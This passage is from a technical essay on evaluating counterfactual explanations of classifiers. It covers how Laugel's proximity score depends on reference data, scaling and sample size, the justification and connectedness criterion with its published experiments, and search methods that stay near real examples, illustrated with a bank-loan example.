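Measuring the baseline is safer than assuming it. The bank can set aside some real customers whom the model correctly approved and leave them out of the reference set. It then computes P for each, using the same distance and reference set as for the counterfactual, and reports what percentage score lower than the counterfactual. If 190 of 200 held-out customers score lower, the counterfactual is at the 95th percentile. The percentile has the same meaning with two features or 50, and it takes account of clusters, correlations and isolated customers.

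The number of held-out customers limits how much the percentile can show. If the counterfactual were another real customer, it would have one chance in m + 1 of scoring higher than all m held-out customers. With 19 held-out customers, that is one chance in 20, so a bank that wants stronger evidence needs to hold out more customers.

A small class may have no examples to spare. In that case, each reference example can be left out in turn, as with A, B, C and D above. The left-out example must not count as its own neighbour, and it must also be excluded when calculating the denominator, which is easy to miss. *Optimised one-class classification performance* (Lenz, Peralta and Cornelis, 2021) describes this correction, in which the next nearest neighbour replaces the left-out example if that example is among the neighbours that determine the denominator.

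Without this step, A's score would be 1 instead of 0.71. A's nearest neighbour is B, at a distance of 1, and B's nearest neighbour is A itself, so the score would be 1/1. In general, the uncorrected denominator is the smaller of r and s, and the score becomes max(1, P), which is again LOF with one neighbour. No real example could then score below 1. On the iris data, the Growing Spheres counterfactual, which scores 0.82, would appear closer to the data than every real flower.

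Counterfactuals usually lie near the decision boundary, while held-out customers come from the whole class. Customers at the sparse edge of a class may well score higher than those in the middle, because their nearest neighbours tend to lie further in, towards the denser middle. If the model returns a probability, the bank could compare the counterfactual only with held-out customers whom the model narrowly approved. This would show whether a high score is normal near the boundary, but the sample would be smaller.

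### How well the ratio detects outliers

A percentile makes the scale of P interpretable, but it doesn't change how P ranks counterfactuals. If the ratio is a noisy guide to class membership, its percentiles will be noisy too. Lenz, Peralta and Cornelis (2021) tested this on real data in *Average Localised Proximity*. They turned 50 datasets from a public repository into 246 one-class problems. In each problem, a method used examples of only one class to separate new members of that class from members of the others.

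They measured success by the AUROC, which is the chance that a method rates a random member of the class as more typical than a random non-member. A perfect method gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Their version of the ratio, localised nearest-neighbour distance, allows any number of neighbours k. It divides the distance to the kth nearest neighbour by that neighbour's distance to its own kth nearest neighbour, so k = 1 gives P. For each method they looked for the best default setting across the datasets, where n is the number of examples in the class:

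| Method | Average AUROC | Best default number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Average localised proximity | 0.817 | 5.5 log n and 6 log n |
| Support vector machine | 0.814 | not applicable |
| Plain nearest-neighbour distance | 0.805 | 1 |
| LOF | 0.803 | 2.5 log n |
| Localised nearest-neighbour distance | 0.781 | 3.4 log n |

The ratio ranked eighth of the nine methods in the full comparison, with strong evidence that LOF and the plain distance beat it. It did best with many neighbours, at k = 3.4 log n, which is about 23 for a class of 1,000 examples if the logarithm is natural. Schubert writes that the formula makes most sense with k = 1 and suggests averaging over neighbours, as LOF does, when k is larger. The results support the averaging but not the preference for a single neighbour.

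Lenz and colleagues attribute the noise in the score to its denominator, a single distance between two training examples. Such distances vary at random in any dataset, and this variation directly affects the score. Their proposed score, average localised proximity, averages over several neighbours and several distances to reduce this noise.

The effect of the local denominator differs greatly between problems. Compared with the plain distance, it lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.752 for one class in a dataset of breast tumours and raised it from 0.566 to 0.848 for the other. It made little difference on the full iris data, with four features, where the AUROCs for the three species were 1.000, 0.974 and 0.942 with the plain distance and 1.000, 0.962 and 0.916 with the ratio.

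A poor choice of k does not explain the result. In their second study, Lenz and colleagues tuned each method separately for every problem, using examples from outside the class. The ratio improved a good deal but remained the worst of the five methods. Even after tuning, it did worse than average localised proximity did with default settings. A single neighbour was the best choice for the ratio in only 8.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 39 per cent for the plain distance.

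These experiments tested how well the methods tell real classes apart, but a counterfactual is an artificial point that may lie where no class has any examples. A method that confuses two similar species of iris might still recognise that a negative income is unrealistic. The results therefore count against P less directly than an experiment with counterfactuals would. They suggest that a researcher should calibrate the plain distance to the nearest reference example in the same way, by comparing it with the distances of held-out examples, and check whether dividing by a neighbour's distance improves on it.

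## How much does the score depend on the reference data?

Only two real examples enter the formula for P directly: a₀, the one nearest to the counterfactual, and a₀'s own nearest neighbour. The rest of the reference set matters only because it lies further away. A single record can therefore transform a score, as the four approved applicants A(2, 2), B(2, 3), C(3, 2) and D(8, 2) show. Each row below makes one change to the data and gives the new P for e1 at (2, 1.5), e2 at (2, −2) and e3 at (6, 2):

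| Change | e1 | e2 | e3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Delete D | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Delete A | 0.79 | 2.92 | 0.4 |
| Add a customer at (8.1, 2) | 0.5 | 4 | 20 |
| Add an exact copy of A | undefined | undefined | 0.4 |
| Multiply all savings figures by ten | 5 | 40 | 0.4 |

Without D, the nearest approved applicant to e3 is C. The distance grows from 2 to 3, which raises the score by a factor of only 1.5. The rest of the increase comes from the denominator, which drops from 5 to 1 because C has a close neighbour and D had none.

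Deleting A raises the score of e1 but lowers the score of e2, the counterfactual with negative savings. Both scores should rise, because a counterfactual that loses its nearest real customer should look less plausible. The score of e2 falls because C is only slightly further from e2 than A was, while the distance from C to its own nearest neighbour grows from 1 to 1.41.

Adding data can make the score misleading in the same way. Suppose we add a second high earner, on £81,000. If anything, this customer is a reason to take e3 more seriously, but they are only 0.1 from D, so P for e3 rises from 0.4 to 20.

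Changes to the reference data affect more scores under the pairwise-scaled distance, because its denominator includes every pair. Deleting D raises the distance from 0.15 to 0.44 for e1, from 1.17 to 3.51 for e2 and from 0.59 to 2.64 for e3, but the order stays the same.

### Duplicates and units

Merging identical records removes the zero denominator that an exact copy of A causes, but it does not help with near-copies. If the second customer has saved £5 more than A, the two are 0.001 apart, and P for e1 is 500. If the bank rounds savings to the nearest £100 before merging, P is 0.5 again, so a rounding rule that few people would think to mention changes the score by a factor of 1,000.

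Duplicates also interfere with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a statistic would vary between samples. The bootstrap draws n records from the original n with replacement. In a large sample, about 42 per cent of the distinct records drawn appear more than once, so about the same share of counterfactuals would have a denominator of zero. Drawing smaller samples without replacement avoids these repeats.

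The last row of the table again shows the effect of units. Measuring savings in smaller units increases the distance from e1 to A but not the distance from A to C.

Dividing each feature by its spread stops the choice of unit from affecting the scores, but every score then depends on the records used to calculate the spread. *CARE* (Rasouli and Yu, 2021), a search method that includes Laugel's score among its objectives, divides numerical features by their standard deviations. Suppose the bank does this with its four approved applicants. With D included, the standard deviation is 2.49 for income and 0.43 for savings, and P for e1 is 2.9. Without D, both standard deviations are 0.47, and P for e1 is 0.5. D is far from e1, and deleting it made no difference to this score before the bank rescaled the data.

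Lenz and colleagues use the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, so that a few extreme values do not set the scale. The MAD has the same advantage, but it is zero whenever more than half the customers share a value. This happens with savings among the four applicants, and it would happen at most banks with a feature such as the number of missed payments. The bank then needs a fallback scale, which also affects P.

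### More data, higher scores

Single records have erratic effects, but the growth of a whole dataset has a predictable one. When n examples fill a fixed region of d dimensions, each has about 1/n of the volume to itself, and the width of that share is proportional to n^(−1/d). Distances between neighbours shrink at the same rate. Penrose and Yukich (2009), in *Laws of large numbers and nearest neighbor distances*, study the limit behind this rule. For the average distance from an example to its nearest neighbour, it gives

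$$\bar D_n\approx\frac{\Gamma(1+1/d)}{\omega_d^{1/d}}\left(\int f(y)^{1-1/d}\,dy\right)n^{-1/d}$$

Here f is the density of the data, ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The limit was already known, and Penrose and Yukich established when it holds. For example, it holds if the data fill a few bounded convex regions and the density inside them stays between a positive minimum and a finite maximum. For examples scattered evenly over a square with sides of length 1, the average distance is about 0.5/√n.

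If a counterfactual lies 0.5 outside that square, 100 examples with an average spacing of 0.05 give it a P of about 0.5/0.05 = 10. With 10,000 examples, the spacing falls to 0.005 and P rises to about 100, although the counterfactual has not moved and the class occupies the same region. In general, with n examples in d dimensions, P for a point at a fixed distance outside the data grows as n^(1/d), so doubling P takes eight times as much data in three dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten.

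For points inside the data, the numerator and denominator of P shrink together as the sample grows, so its typical value stays about the same. More data therefore separates points outside the class more clearly from points inside it, which is an advantage of the score. By contrast, the denominator of the pairwise-scaled distance hardly changes with sample size, so that score stays steady for points outside the data and shrinks for points inside.

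Scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable. Suppose a bank has 100,000 approved customers and 1,000 refused ones, with each group spread evenly over a two-dimensional region of the same size. A counterfactual approval would score about ten times as high as a counterfactual refusal equally far outside its class, so an average over both kinds would mix two scales.

Incomes have no fixed upper limit, which complicates the rule. A larger sample will probably include people in the gap between C and D, and P for e3 could fall or rise depending on where they lie. A high score in a thinly populated area may show only that the bank has seen few such customers. Penrose and Yukich also prove that with long-tailed data, isolated examples can stop the average neighbour distance from following the rule.

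The result also assumes that the data have a density, but records are discrete. Penrose and Yukich note that without a density, the right scaling may be a much stranger function of n. If the bank records income and savings in whole thousands of pounds and merges duplicates, any two remaining records differ by at least £1,000 in income, savings or both. P then stops growing once every possible combination of income and savings is in the data.

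### Which examples belong in the reference set?

Laugel's formula uses only examples of the predicted class. Rasouli and Yu defend this restriction against methods that measure closeness to the entire training set. A sparse counterfactual, which changes only one or two features, is almost automatically fairly close to the data as a whole, but it can still be far from the examples that belong to its class and share its new values.

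*Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) illustrates the same point with a house that a model values below £500,000. Changing only the number of bedrooms raises the valuation above that price. The altered house still resembles many houses in the data, but its floor area is typical of the cheaper ones, so it is unlike real houses worth more than £500,000.

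The bank can run into the same problem. Suppose it refused two applicants without savings, with incomes of £40,000 and £45,000, and its model approves a counterfactual with an income of £50,000 and no savings. If the reference data includes refused applicants, the nearest example is 0.5 away and has a neighbour 0.5 from it, so P is 1. If it includes only approved applicants, the nearest example is C, 2.83 away, and P is 2.83. The second score is higher because the bank has never approved anyone without savings.

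The restriction works less well when the classes are ranges of a continuous quantity. Rasouli and Yu, for example, divide house prices at the quartiles and treat each quarter as a class. A house just below a cut-off is then left out of the reference data for a counterfactual just above it, however similar the two are. The remaining examples are also further apart because there are fewer of them. Rasouli and Yu train on 80 per cent of 506 houses, so each quarter contains about 100 before they remove any that the model predicts wrongly.

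Other evaluations use different reference data. The closeness measure in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* searches the whole training set, while the trust score in the same paper keeps a separate set for each class and compares the distances to them. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) uses only training examples of the target class, but its formula does not require the model to have classified them correctly.

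The correct-prediction filter keeps only the reference examples that the model classifies correctly, so it changes little when the model is accurate but can remove much of the class when it is not. For example, Laugel trained a classifier to predict whether news articles would be popular, with two classes of equal size, and its test accuracy was 0.66. Applying the filter to the test articles would discard about a third of them.

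Whether this raises or lowers P depends on which examples are removed. Suppose a dataset contains 50 fraudulent payments and the model detects 20. If those 20 were a random selection, the typical spacing in two dimensions would grow by a factor of √2.5. A counterfactual well outside the class would then score about 37 per cent lower, so it would look more plausible because the model missed the other 30 payments.

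Errors are rarely random, though, and tend to cluster near the decision boundary, where many counterfactuals also lie. Removing those examples increases the distance to a₀. If A later defaulted and the bank relabelled A as a case it should have refused, e1 would rise from 0.5 to 0.79. In a very rare class, the filter may leave one example or none, and P requires at least two.

Two models trained on the same records will usually have different reference sets, so differences in their scores reflect both the quality of the explanations and which examples each model misclassifies. Computing P with and without the filter would show how much the errors matter. A fixed reference set of examples that both models classify correctly would make the comparison fairer, but it would be smaller.

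If a model has memorised its training examples, the filter removes almost none of them, because the model's predictions match nearly all of their labels, including the wrong ones. On held-out data, the filter removes cases that the model really gets wrong. Laugel's group uses training data to connect an explanation to what the model learned from. Held-out data are suited to checking whether the counterfactual resembles new cases that the model classifies correctly.

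With the common split of 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, the held-out set is also a quarter the size of the training set. In two dimensions, this difference in size alone roughly halves the score of a counterfactual well outside the data.

### Categories and numbers together

A bank also knows its customers' occupations, but the data contain no measure of how far a teacher is from a plumber. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* gives occupation as an example of a feature for which distance may have no clear meaning, and notes that experts disagree on suitable distances. Laugel avoids the problem in his thesis by dropping unordered categories from the datasets. That is reasonable for testing a search method, but those experiments offer no guidance on mixed data.

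Numbering the categories can create an order that does not exist. If teacher is 1, plumber is 2 and nurse is 3, straight-line (Euclidean) distance puts teachers closer to plumbers than to nurses. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that evaluations usually default to generic measures such as Euclidean or Gower distance.

Gower distance handles both kinds of feature. With m features, it is

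$$d_G(x,x')=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\delta_j,\qquad \delta_j=\begin{cases}|x_j-x'_j|/R_j & \text{numerical}\\ 0\text{ or }1 & \text{categorical}\end{cases}$$

R_j is the range of feature j in the training data. A categorical feature contributes 0 if the values match and 1 if they differ. Rasouli and Yu use this distance to measure how much a counterfactual changes the original input.

Under this distance, a change of occupation counts as much as a move from the lowest income in the data to the highest. Suppose a counterfactual differs from an approved customer, a₀, only in occupation, and a₀'s nearest neighbour differs from a₀ only by £3,000 in income, where incomes span £60,000. The numerator is 1/m and the denominator is 0.05/m, so P is 20. If the nearest neighbour also differed only in occupation, the same counterfactual would score 1. Much of the score therefore depends on whether a₀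 has a neighbour with the same categories.

The ranges used in Gower distance make the score sensitive to extreme values again. Across the four approved applicants, incomes span £60,000 and savings span £5,000, and P for e1 is 3. Without applicant D, incomes span £10,000, and P falls to 0.5.

*CEL* instead measures change distance by combining Euclidean distance for continuous features with Hamming distance, a count of mismatches, for discrete ones. Each part is weighted by the number of features of that kind. The weights keep a small group of features from dominating merely because of its type, but they do not determine how large a change in income is equivalent to a change of occupation.

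Van Looveren and Klaise estimate distances between categories from data. One of their options treats two occupations as similar if the model makes similar predictions for them. Another compares occupations by how they relate to the other features. They then place the categories along a line so that a search can move between them. Distances based on the model's predictions are questionable for judging plausibility, because two very different occupations could be close together just because the model treats them alike. Distances based on the other features are more suitable, since they depend on the customers.

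*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* proposes a latent distance. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress each record into a few numbers and to reconstruct the record from them. The distance between two records is the distance between their compressed versions. Researchers no longer have to decide by hand how to weigh a difference in income against a difference in occupation, but P then depends on the network's design and training. Because the network has learned only from real records, it may not place a negative income far from ordinary ones. If P used the same latent space that some methods search for counterfactuals, it would also favour those methods.

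Duplicates are common in mixed data, whatever distance is used. Ten yes-or-no features allow only 1,024 different records, so 5,000 customers described by them must include many exact copies. Merging the copies makes P computable, but 500 identical customers then count no more than one unusual customer. A counterfactual scores 0 if it matches the 500 customers or the unusual one. Reporting how many customers were merged into a₀ would let a reader see which case applies.

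### When the explainer has no data

All these choices assume access to real examples, which an explainer in the strict post-hoc setting lacks. Laugel therefore writes in his thesis that using such criteria as objectives in that setting is "obviously impossible by design". He suggests using them to evaluate explanations afterwards, or giving up some of the strict assumptions and studying the downsides of doing so.

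Evaluating an explanation afterwards still requires the data. The bank that trained the model can compute P, but the refused applicant cannot, nor can a physician who bought a diagnostic tool. They would have to trust the bank or the manufacturer. That trust matters because the choice of reference set can change the score a lot. A bank that wanted to defend e3 could keep D, and a critic could call D an error and remove it.

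An outsider with some relevant data can compute a substitute score. Van Looveren and Klaise take an unlabelled sample of the training data and let the model assign the classes, so they need no true labels. An auditor who cannot see the training data could let the model label public records about similar borrowers. The resulting score shows whether the counterfactual resembles people the model approves, but without true labels the auditor cannot exclude people the model approved by mistake. The score also depends on how well the public records represent the bank's customers.

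Sharing the reference data would make P easier to check, but it may expose customers' information. Even without the data, an applicant who sees a P of 0 learns that a real customer has exactly the values in the explanation.

### What to report with a score

Another researcher can reproduce P only with the following information:

- where the reference examples came from, and whether the model was trained on them;
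- how many remained in each class after the correct-prediction filter, and how accurate the model was;
- the distance formula, the scaling of each feature, the data that determined the scaling and the treatment of categories;
- the rules for rounding, duplicates and ties, and the number of counterfactuals with an undefined score;
- the numerator and denominator of each score as well as their ratio.

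Dropping undefined scores without saying so would bias the results, because zero denominators occur where many customers are alike.

The original demonstration does not report everything on this list. Laugel and colleagues give the training share, the type of classifier and its accuracy, but not the size of the filtered reference set or the two distances behind each score. Iris measurements are recorded to the nearest millimetre, so different flowers can have identical values when only two features are used. Laugel and colleagues do not describe how they handled these duplicates.

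A few lines are enough to report the score for e3. The nearest of the four correctly approved training applicants is 2 from the counterfactual and 5 from its own nearest neighbour, so P is 2/5, or 0.4. Distances are straight-line, with income in units of £10,000 and savings in units of £5,000, and there are no duplicates. If the nearest applicant were removed, P would rise to 3.

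## Does a good score show that a counterfactual is justified by the data?

The proximity score does not depend on how the model classifies the points between a counterfactual and its nearest reference example. For example, e1 has an income of £20,000, savings of £7,500 and a P of 0.5 because it is close to Customer A. Suppose the model rejects everyone with savings below £8,500, except in a small pocket around e1, where incomes run from £19,000 to £21,000 and savings from £7,000 to £8,000. P is still 0.5, even though the pocket contains no real customers and the model rejects applicants between e1 and A.

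Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path links it to a correctly classified training example without leaving the predicted class. For a counterfactual e and a training example a, there must be a continuous function h with

$$h(0)=a,\qquad h(1)=e,\qquad f(h(t))=f(e)\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,1]$$

The path may bend, and *a* need not be the nearest example. The idea is that a user who trusts the model's treatment of *a* can extend that trust along the path to *e*. In the workshop paper, Laugel and colleagues call the same property connectedness and say it complements proximity, because two points can be close without such a path between them.

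### Connected but far away

A counterfactual can also have a poor score and still be justified. Suppose a logistic regression ignores savings and approves everyone with an income above £15,000. It approves e2, which has an income of £20,000, savings of minus £10,000 and a P of 4. Everyone on the straight line from e2 to A also earns £20,000, so the model approves them all and e2 is justified. A counterfactual with the same income and savings of minus £1 million would also be justified, with a P of 202.

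The same holds for any logistic regression. Each class occupies one side of a flat boundary, and a straight line between two points on the same side never crosses it. If the model classifies at least one example of a class correctly, every counterfactual of that class is connected.

Even the negative salary can meet this definition. For someone with £2,000 in savings, the model with the squared income term approves two separate ranges of income, one of them negative. If each pound of savings also adds a fixed amount to the model's score, the model approves anyone with enough savings, whatever their income. A path can then start at an income of −£1,000, raise the savings until income no longer matters, raise the income to £26,000 and bring the savings back down. The model approves every point on this path, although the first part describes impossible people. The definition restricts which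 class the model predicts along the path, but it doesn't require the cases to be plausible.

A low P guarantees a path if the counterfactual is closer to its nearest reference example, a₀, than a₀ is to the decision boundary. The straight line between them then can't cross the boundary, so the counterfactual is justified. If a₀ is a distance m from the boundary and s from its own nearest neighbour, the condition is P < m/s. In the pocket example, A is 0.3 from the boundary and 1 from its neighbour, so P would have to be below 0.3 to guarantee a path.

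The formula for P does not include m, but anyone who can query the model can test many closely spaced points along the straight line from the counterfactual to a₀. If the model gives all of them the counterfactual's predicted class, the counterfactual is very probably justified. If it gives some of them another class, the counterfactual may still be justified, because a curved path within the predicted class may connect it to a₀.

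### From a path to a chain of points

No program can check every point on every possible path, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with an ε-chain, a finite sequence of points from e to a in which each point is less than ε from the next. If the model assigns them all to the same class, e is ε-justified by a. Only a has to be a training example, and the points in between are artificial.

Whether a counterfactual counts as justified depends partly on ε. In the example, savings between £8,000 and £8,500 separate the pocket from the main region of approval, a gap of 0.1 in the bank's units. A chain with an ε of 0.2 can step across this gap, so e1 would wrongly count as justified.

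Laugel and colleagues look for chains with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that groups points by how densely they are packed. Its minPts setting is the number of points that must lie within ε of each other to form a cluster. When minPts is 2, two points belong to the same cluster exactly when a chain of points in the dataset joins them. A program can therefore sample many artificial points, keep those with the counterfactual's predicted class, add the real examples and check which points share a cluster with a real example.

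### How common are unjustified regions?

Local Risk Assessment uses this method to search the surroundings of an original input before any explainer has run. It finds the nearest training example that the model correctly assigns to a different class, then draws a ball around the input that just reaches this example. A search for the smallest change can stay within the ball, because the real example on its edge is itself a justified counterfactual. The procedure samples points evenly inside the ball, keeps those that the model assigns to the real example's class, and clusters them with that example to identify the justified points, which are those in its cluster.

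The other clusters may still connect to a different example, or to the same one by a path outside the ball. The procedure therefore samples the layer between the nearest example and the second nearest, and joins the new points to any old cluster within ε. It continues outwards, one real example at a time. A cluster is justified if it reaches a real example, and unjustified if it stops growing first or is still unconnected when the training examples run out.

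Laugel and colleagues applied the procedure to the test inputs of four datasets. Half-moons is an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, and the recidivism data concern reoffending in the United States. The main model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 200. The last column gives the average share of counterfactual points in the ball that were unjustified:

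| Data and model | Inputs with an unjustified point nearby | Average unjustified share |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The figures in the middle column look worse than they are, because an input counts as at risk even if the procedure finds only one small pocket near it, and many inputs may be near the same pocket. The last column better indicates how often a search might end in the wrong place, but it varies greatly between inputs, with a standard deviation of 30.8 percentage points on the recidivism data.

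### Do search methods end up in them?

A second procedure, Vulnerability Evaluation, tests the explainers themselves. It uses only inputs for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactual points are unjustified. For each input, it generates a counterfactual and checks whether a chain connects it to a real example. This time the first ball is centred on the counterfactual and extends to a₀.

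Laugel and colleagues tested Growing Spheres, HCLS and LORE. LORE fits a small decision tree to the model's predictions around the input and looks for a change to a few features that leads to another class. They adapted it to return a single case instead of a rule. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that were justified:

| Data and model | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
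| Iris, random forest | 63 | 63 | 70 |
| Half-moons, random forest | 83 | 67 | 83 |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| Boston housing, random forest | 86 | 84 | 100 |
| Recidivism, random forest | 94 | 94 | 98 |

Laugel and colleagues conclude that these methods are vulnerable by construction, since they cannot distinguish justified regions from unjustified ones. The figures support this, but they should be compared with a random choice. For these inputs, a nearby counterfactual point picked at random would be justified at most 75 per cent of the time. On the Boston and recidivism data, all three methods returned justified counterfactuals more often than that, though they sometimes returned unjustified ones.

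The iris row for the second experiment is doubtful. In the first experiment, the unjustified share for iris averaged 0.05 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.04, so no flower can have come near the 25 per cent required for the second. If the figures are fractions rather than percentages, at most one or two flowers qualified. Laugel leaves iris out when he repeats both experiments in his thesis.

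The results were worse when the experiment was repeated on harder data. For news articles, 30 per cent of the Growing Spheres counterfactuals were justified, compared with 46 per cent for HCLS and 77 per cent for LORE. Across five datasets, the averages were 62 per cent for Growing Spheres, 74 per cent for HCLS and 91 per cent for LORE. The average change distance increased in the same order, from 0.90 for Growing Spheres to 1.38 for HCLS and 1.46 for LORE.

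Laugel interprets this as a trade-off in which a search that stays close to the input is more likely to end in a pocket. The abstract of *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* reports that explanations that are less local reduce the risk. But the three methods differ in many other ways, so comparing them is weak evidence that distance itself causes the difference.

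HCLS often ended in a pocket, even though its search for a higher predicted probability might be expected to lead it out. A model can therefore assign a high probability to a class in a region that contains no training examples of that class.

None of these tests reports P for the same counterfactuals. The workshop paper measures both properties on the iris data, but with different classifiers. For connectedness, it uses a support vector machine with C raised to 50. The paper describes this as strong regularisation, although in scikit-learn a higher C means weaker regularisation and a closer fit to the training data. The model had a test accuracy of 73 per cent and created two small regions that contained no training flowers. For one nearby flower, HCLS and Growing Spheres each returned a counterfactual in one of these regions.

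Over the whole test set, 17.8 per cent of the counterfactuals were unconnected, which would be eight of 45 flowers. How many of those eight had a good proximity score is unknown. The bank's pocket shows that a counterfactual can have a good proximity score and still be unconnected, but no experiment here measures how often this happens.

### Which models are vulnerable?

The thesis also compares five types of classifier on six datasets. On average, 63 per cent of inputs had an unjustified point nearby with a random forest and 54 per cent with XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. The figure was 39 per cent for support vector machines and 29 per cent for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. On the German credit data, it reached 93 per cent for both tree methods. Laugel suspects that combining many weak classifiers creates more isolated regions. Naive Bayes had the lowest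 average of the five but also tended to predict worst.

Some models have no unjustified regions. Logistic regression has none, for the reason given above. A single decision tree has none because each of its final regions takes its class from training examples inside it. The same is true of a classifier that copies the class of the nearest training example. If a point moves straight towards its nearest example, that example remains the nearest, so the predicted class doesn't change.

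The nearest-example classifier makes it harder to attribute unjustified regions to overfitting, in which a model follows accidents of its training data. This classifier overfits as much as a model can, since it reproduces every training label, yet it has no unjustified regions. When Laugel let the three nearest flowers vote instead, the classifier was 98 per cent accurate on the iris data but had unjustified regions.

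Overfitting still matters for other models. On the Boston data, the share of unjustified counterfactuals rose when Laugel allowed deeper trees in the random forest or let the support vector machine fit individual examples more closely. In one half-moons example, reducing the maximum tree depth from 14 to 10 merged a pocket with the main region of its class.

Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, studied a related effect of overfitting. They estimated the chance that a random change of limited size flips a model's prediction, using 1,000 random changes for each training example. On water quality data, this chance rose during training as the decision boundary moved closer to the examples. It rose more slowly in neural networks trained with dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off units.

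Veglianti and colleagues set plausibility aside and did not test for connectedness. In their results, the chance of finding a counterfactual also rose for logistic regression, which cannot have unjustified regions, so a counterfactual that is easy to find may still be justified. Overfitting can shorten the distance to a counterfactual without creating unjustified regions.

### What the test can miss

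The results of both of Laugel's procedures depend on how many points they sample. With too few, they can miss a small pocket, or miss a narrow corridor between two regions and report a connected counterfactual as unjustified.

Laugel sets ε from the sample itself, as the largest distance from any sampled point of the class to its nearest neighbour. A single stray point can make ε so large that everything counts as connected, so he repeats the procedure ten times. He increases the sample size until the unjustified share stops changing. This works in two dimensions, but the number of points required grows exponentially with the number of features, and the running time grows with the square of the number of points. His datasets have fewer than 70 numerical features.

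The answer may be different for images, which have thousands of features. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) examines whether a deep network forms one connected region per class or many small ones. Its method first tries a straight line between two images. If the line leaves the class, the method moves the midpoint back into the class and tries again. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) reports that experiments in the 2017 paper found that such paths can connect images with the same predicted class.

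*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined all the correctly classified ships in a test set. Of the straight lines between pairs of ships, 89 per cent stayed inside the "ship" region, and a path of one or more such lines connected every pair.

The theory is less settled. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) gives conditions under which pyramidal networks, whose layers do not widen, have connected decision regions. It also constructs a small non-pyramidal network in which the region for one class splits into two pieces. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that such theorems do not settle the question for the classifiers it studies. It extends the search from paths to two-dimensional patches, to test whether a loop inside a region can be filled in without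 leaving the class.

If each class forms a single connected region, every counterfactual passes the test, including one that looks like noise. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments in which adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a classifier, seemed to count as justified. The test would then be little help in checking the image counterfactuals that most need it. But finding paths between real images does not rule out separate pockets of the class that contain no real image, and a counterfactual in such a pocket would fail the test.

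### When the supporting example is an outlier

Like P, the basic definition of justification can rest on a single real example. In *Ijuice*, Kuratomi, Miliou and colleagues (2024) measured how often that example is an outlier, which they defined as having an estimated density among the lowest 5 per cent for its class. They used their earlier method, JUICE, which connects each counterfactual to one training example.

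Across 14 datasets, an average of 9.5 per cent of the supporting examples were outliers, about twice the rate expected from choosing examples at random. The highest rate was 47.3 per cent, on a census dataset. The paper's main comparison used only 19 inputs from that dataset, so if this experiment used the same number, that rate represents nine cases.

Kuratomi and colleagues therefore propose k-justification, which checks for paths from the counterfactual to several of the k nearest training examples of the desired class. The justification ratio is the share of those k examples that connect to the counterfactual. This partly addresses the problem of Customer D, whose isolation gives e3 a good P. If D is a typing error, a path to D gives e3 little support, but paths to A, B and C as well would give it more.

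Their version also handles unordered categories such as occupation, which no continuous path can connect. A path may change one category at a time, move through ordered levels in sequence and change numerical features in small steps, as long as the predicted class stays the same. To check counterfactuals from other methods, Kuratomi and colleagues search for paths to the ten nearest examples and divide each numerical feature into ten steps. Steps this coarse can skip over a narrow gap where the predicted class changes, and the search leaves out paths to more distant examples.

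One of their examples shows how much a counterfactual can differ from the real cases connected to it. For a single salesman under 25 with a low predicted income, their method returned a married man in a professional occupation with some college education. The two real people who supported this counterfactual were a single man in a protective service job and a married clerk, so neither had the recommended occupation. The method required a path between them and the counterfactual, but did not require them to be similar to it. A search method can require both, as Rasouli and Yu's CARE does.

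### Is an artefact a bad explanation?

One objection is that a pocket is a real part of the model. If the bank's model approves e1, an applicant who reaches e1 will get the loan, whether or not data from past customers supports that decision. An explainer that left out the pocket would be less faithful to the classifier.

Laugel and colleagues reply that an explanation must also be useful to its recipient. They argue that, for a physician using a diagnostic tool, an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases would be useless and possibly dangerous. This argument is persuasive when someone will act on the explanation, but it only partly supports connectedness, because a path through regions without data shows only that the model makes the same prediction at both ends, which may be wrong.

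The pocket also has a more practical drawback for the refused applicant. The explanation is right that savings of £7,500 would be enough, but if they save £8,200 to be safe, the model will reject them again.

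## What happens when a search method is made to stay near real examples?

Growing Spheres and HCLS find a counterfactual first, and a researcher scores it afterwards. Other methods use the training data during the search, so their counterfactuals should lie close to real examples. A search that accepts only plausible inputs has fewer candidates, so its smallest available change is at least as large as that of an unrestricted search, and usually larger. In the loan example, ruling out the negative salary nearly doubles the change distance.

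### Searching among compressed records

*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* introduces a method called C-CHVAE. It first trains an autoencoder to compress records and rebuild them. To explain a refusal, the method compresses the applicant's record, changes the compressed numbers slightly, rebuilds a full record and submits it to the classifier. If m is the compressing step and g the rebuilding step, the method looks for the smallest change δ that alters the predicted class:

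$$\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\big(g(m(x)+\delta)\big)\neq f(x)$$

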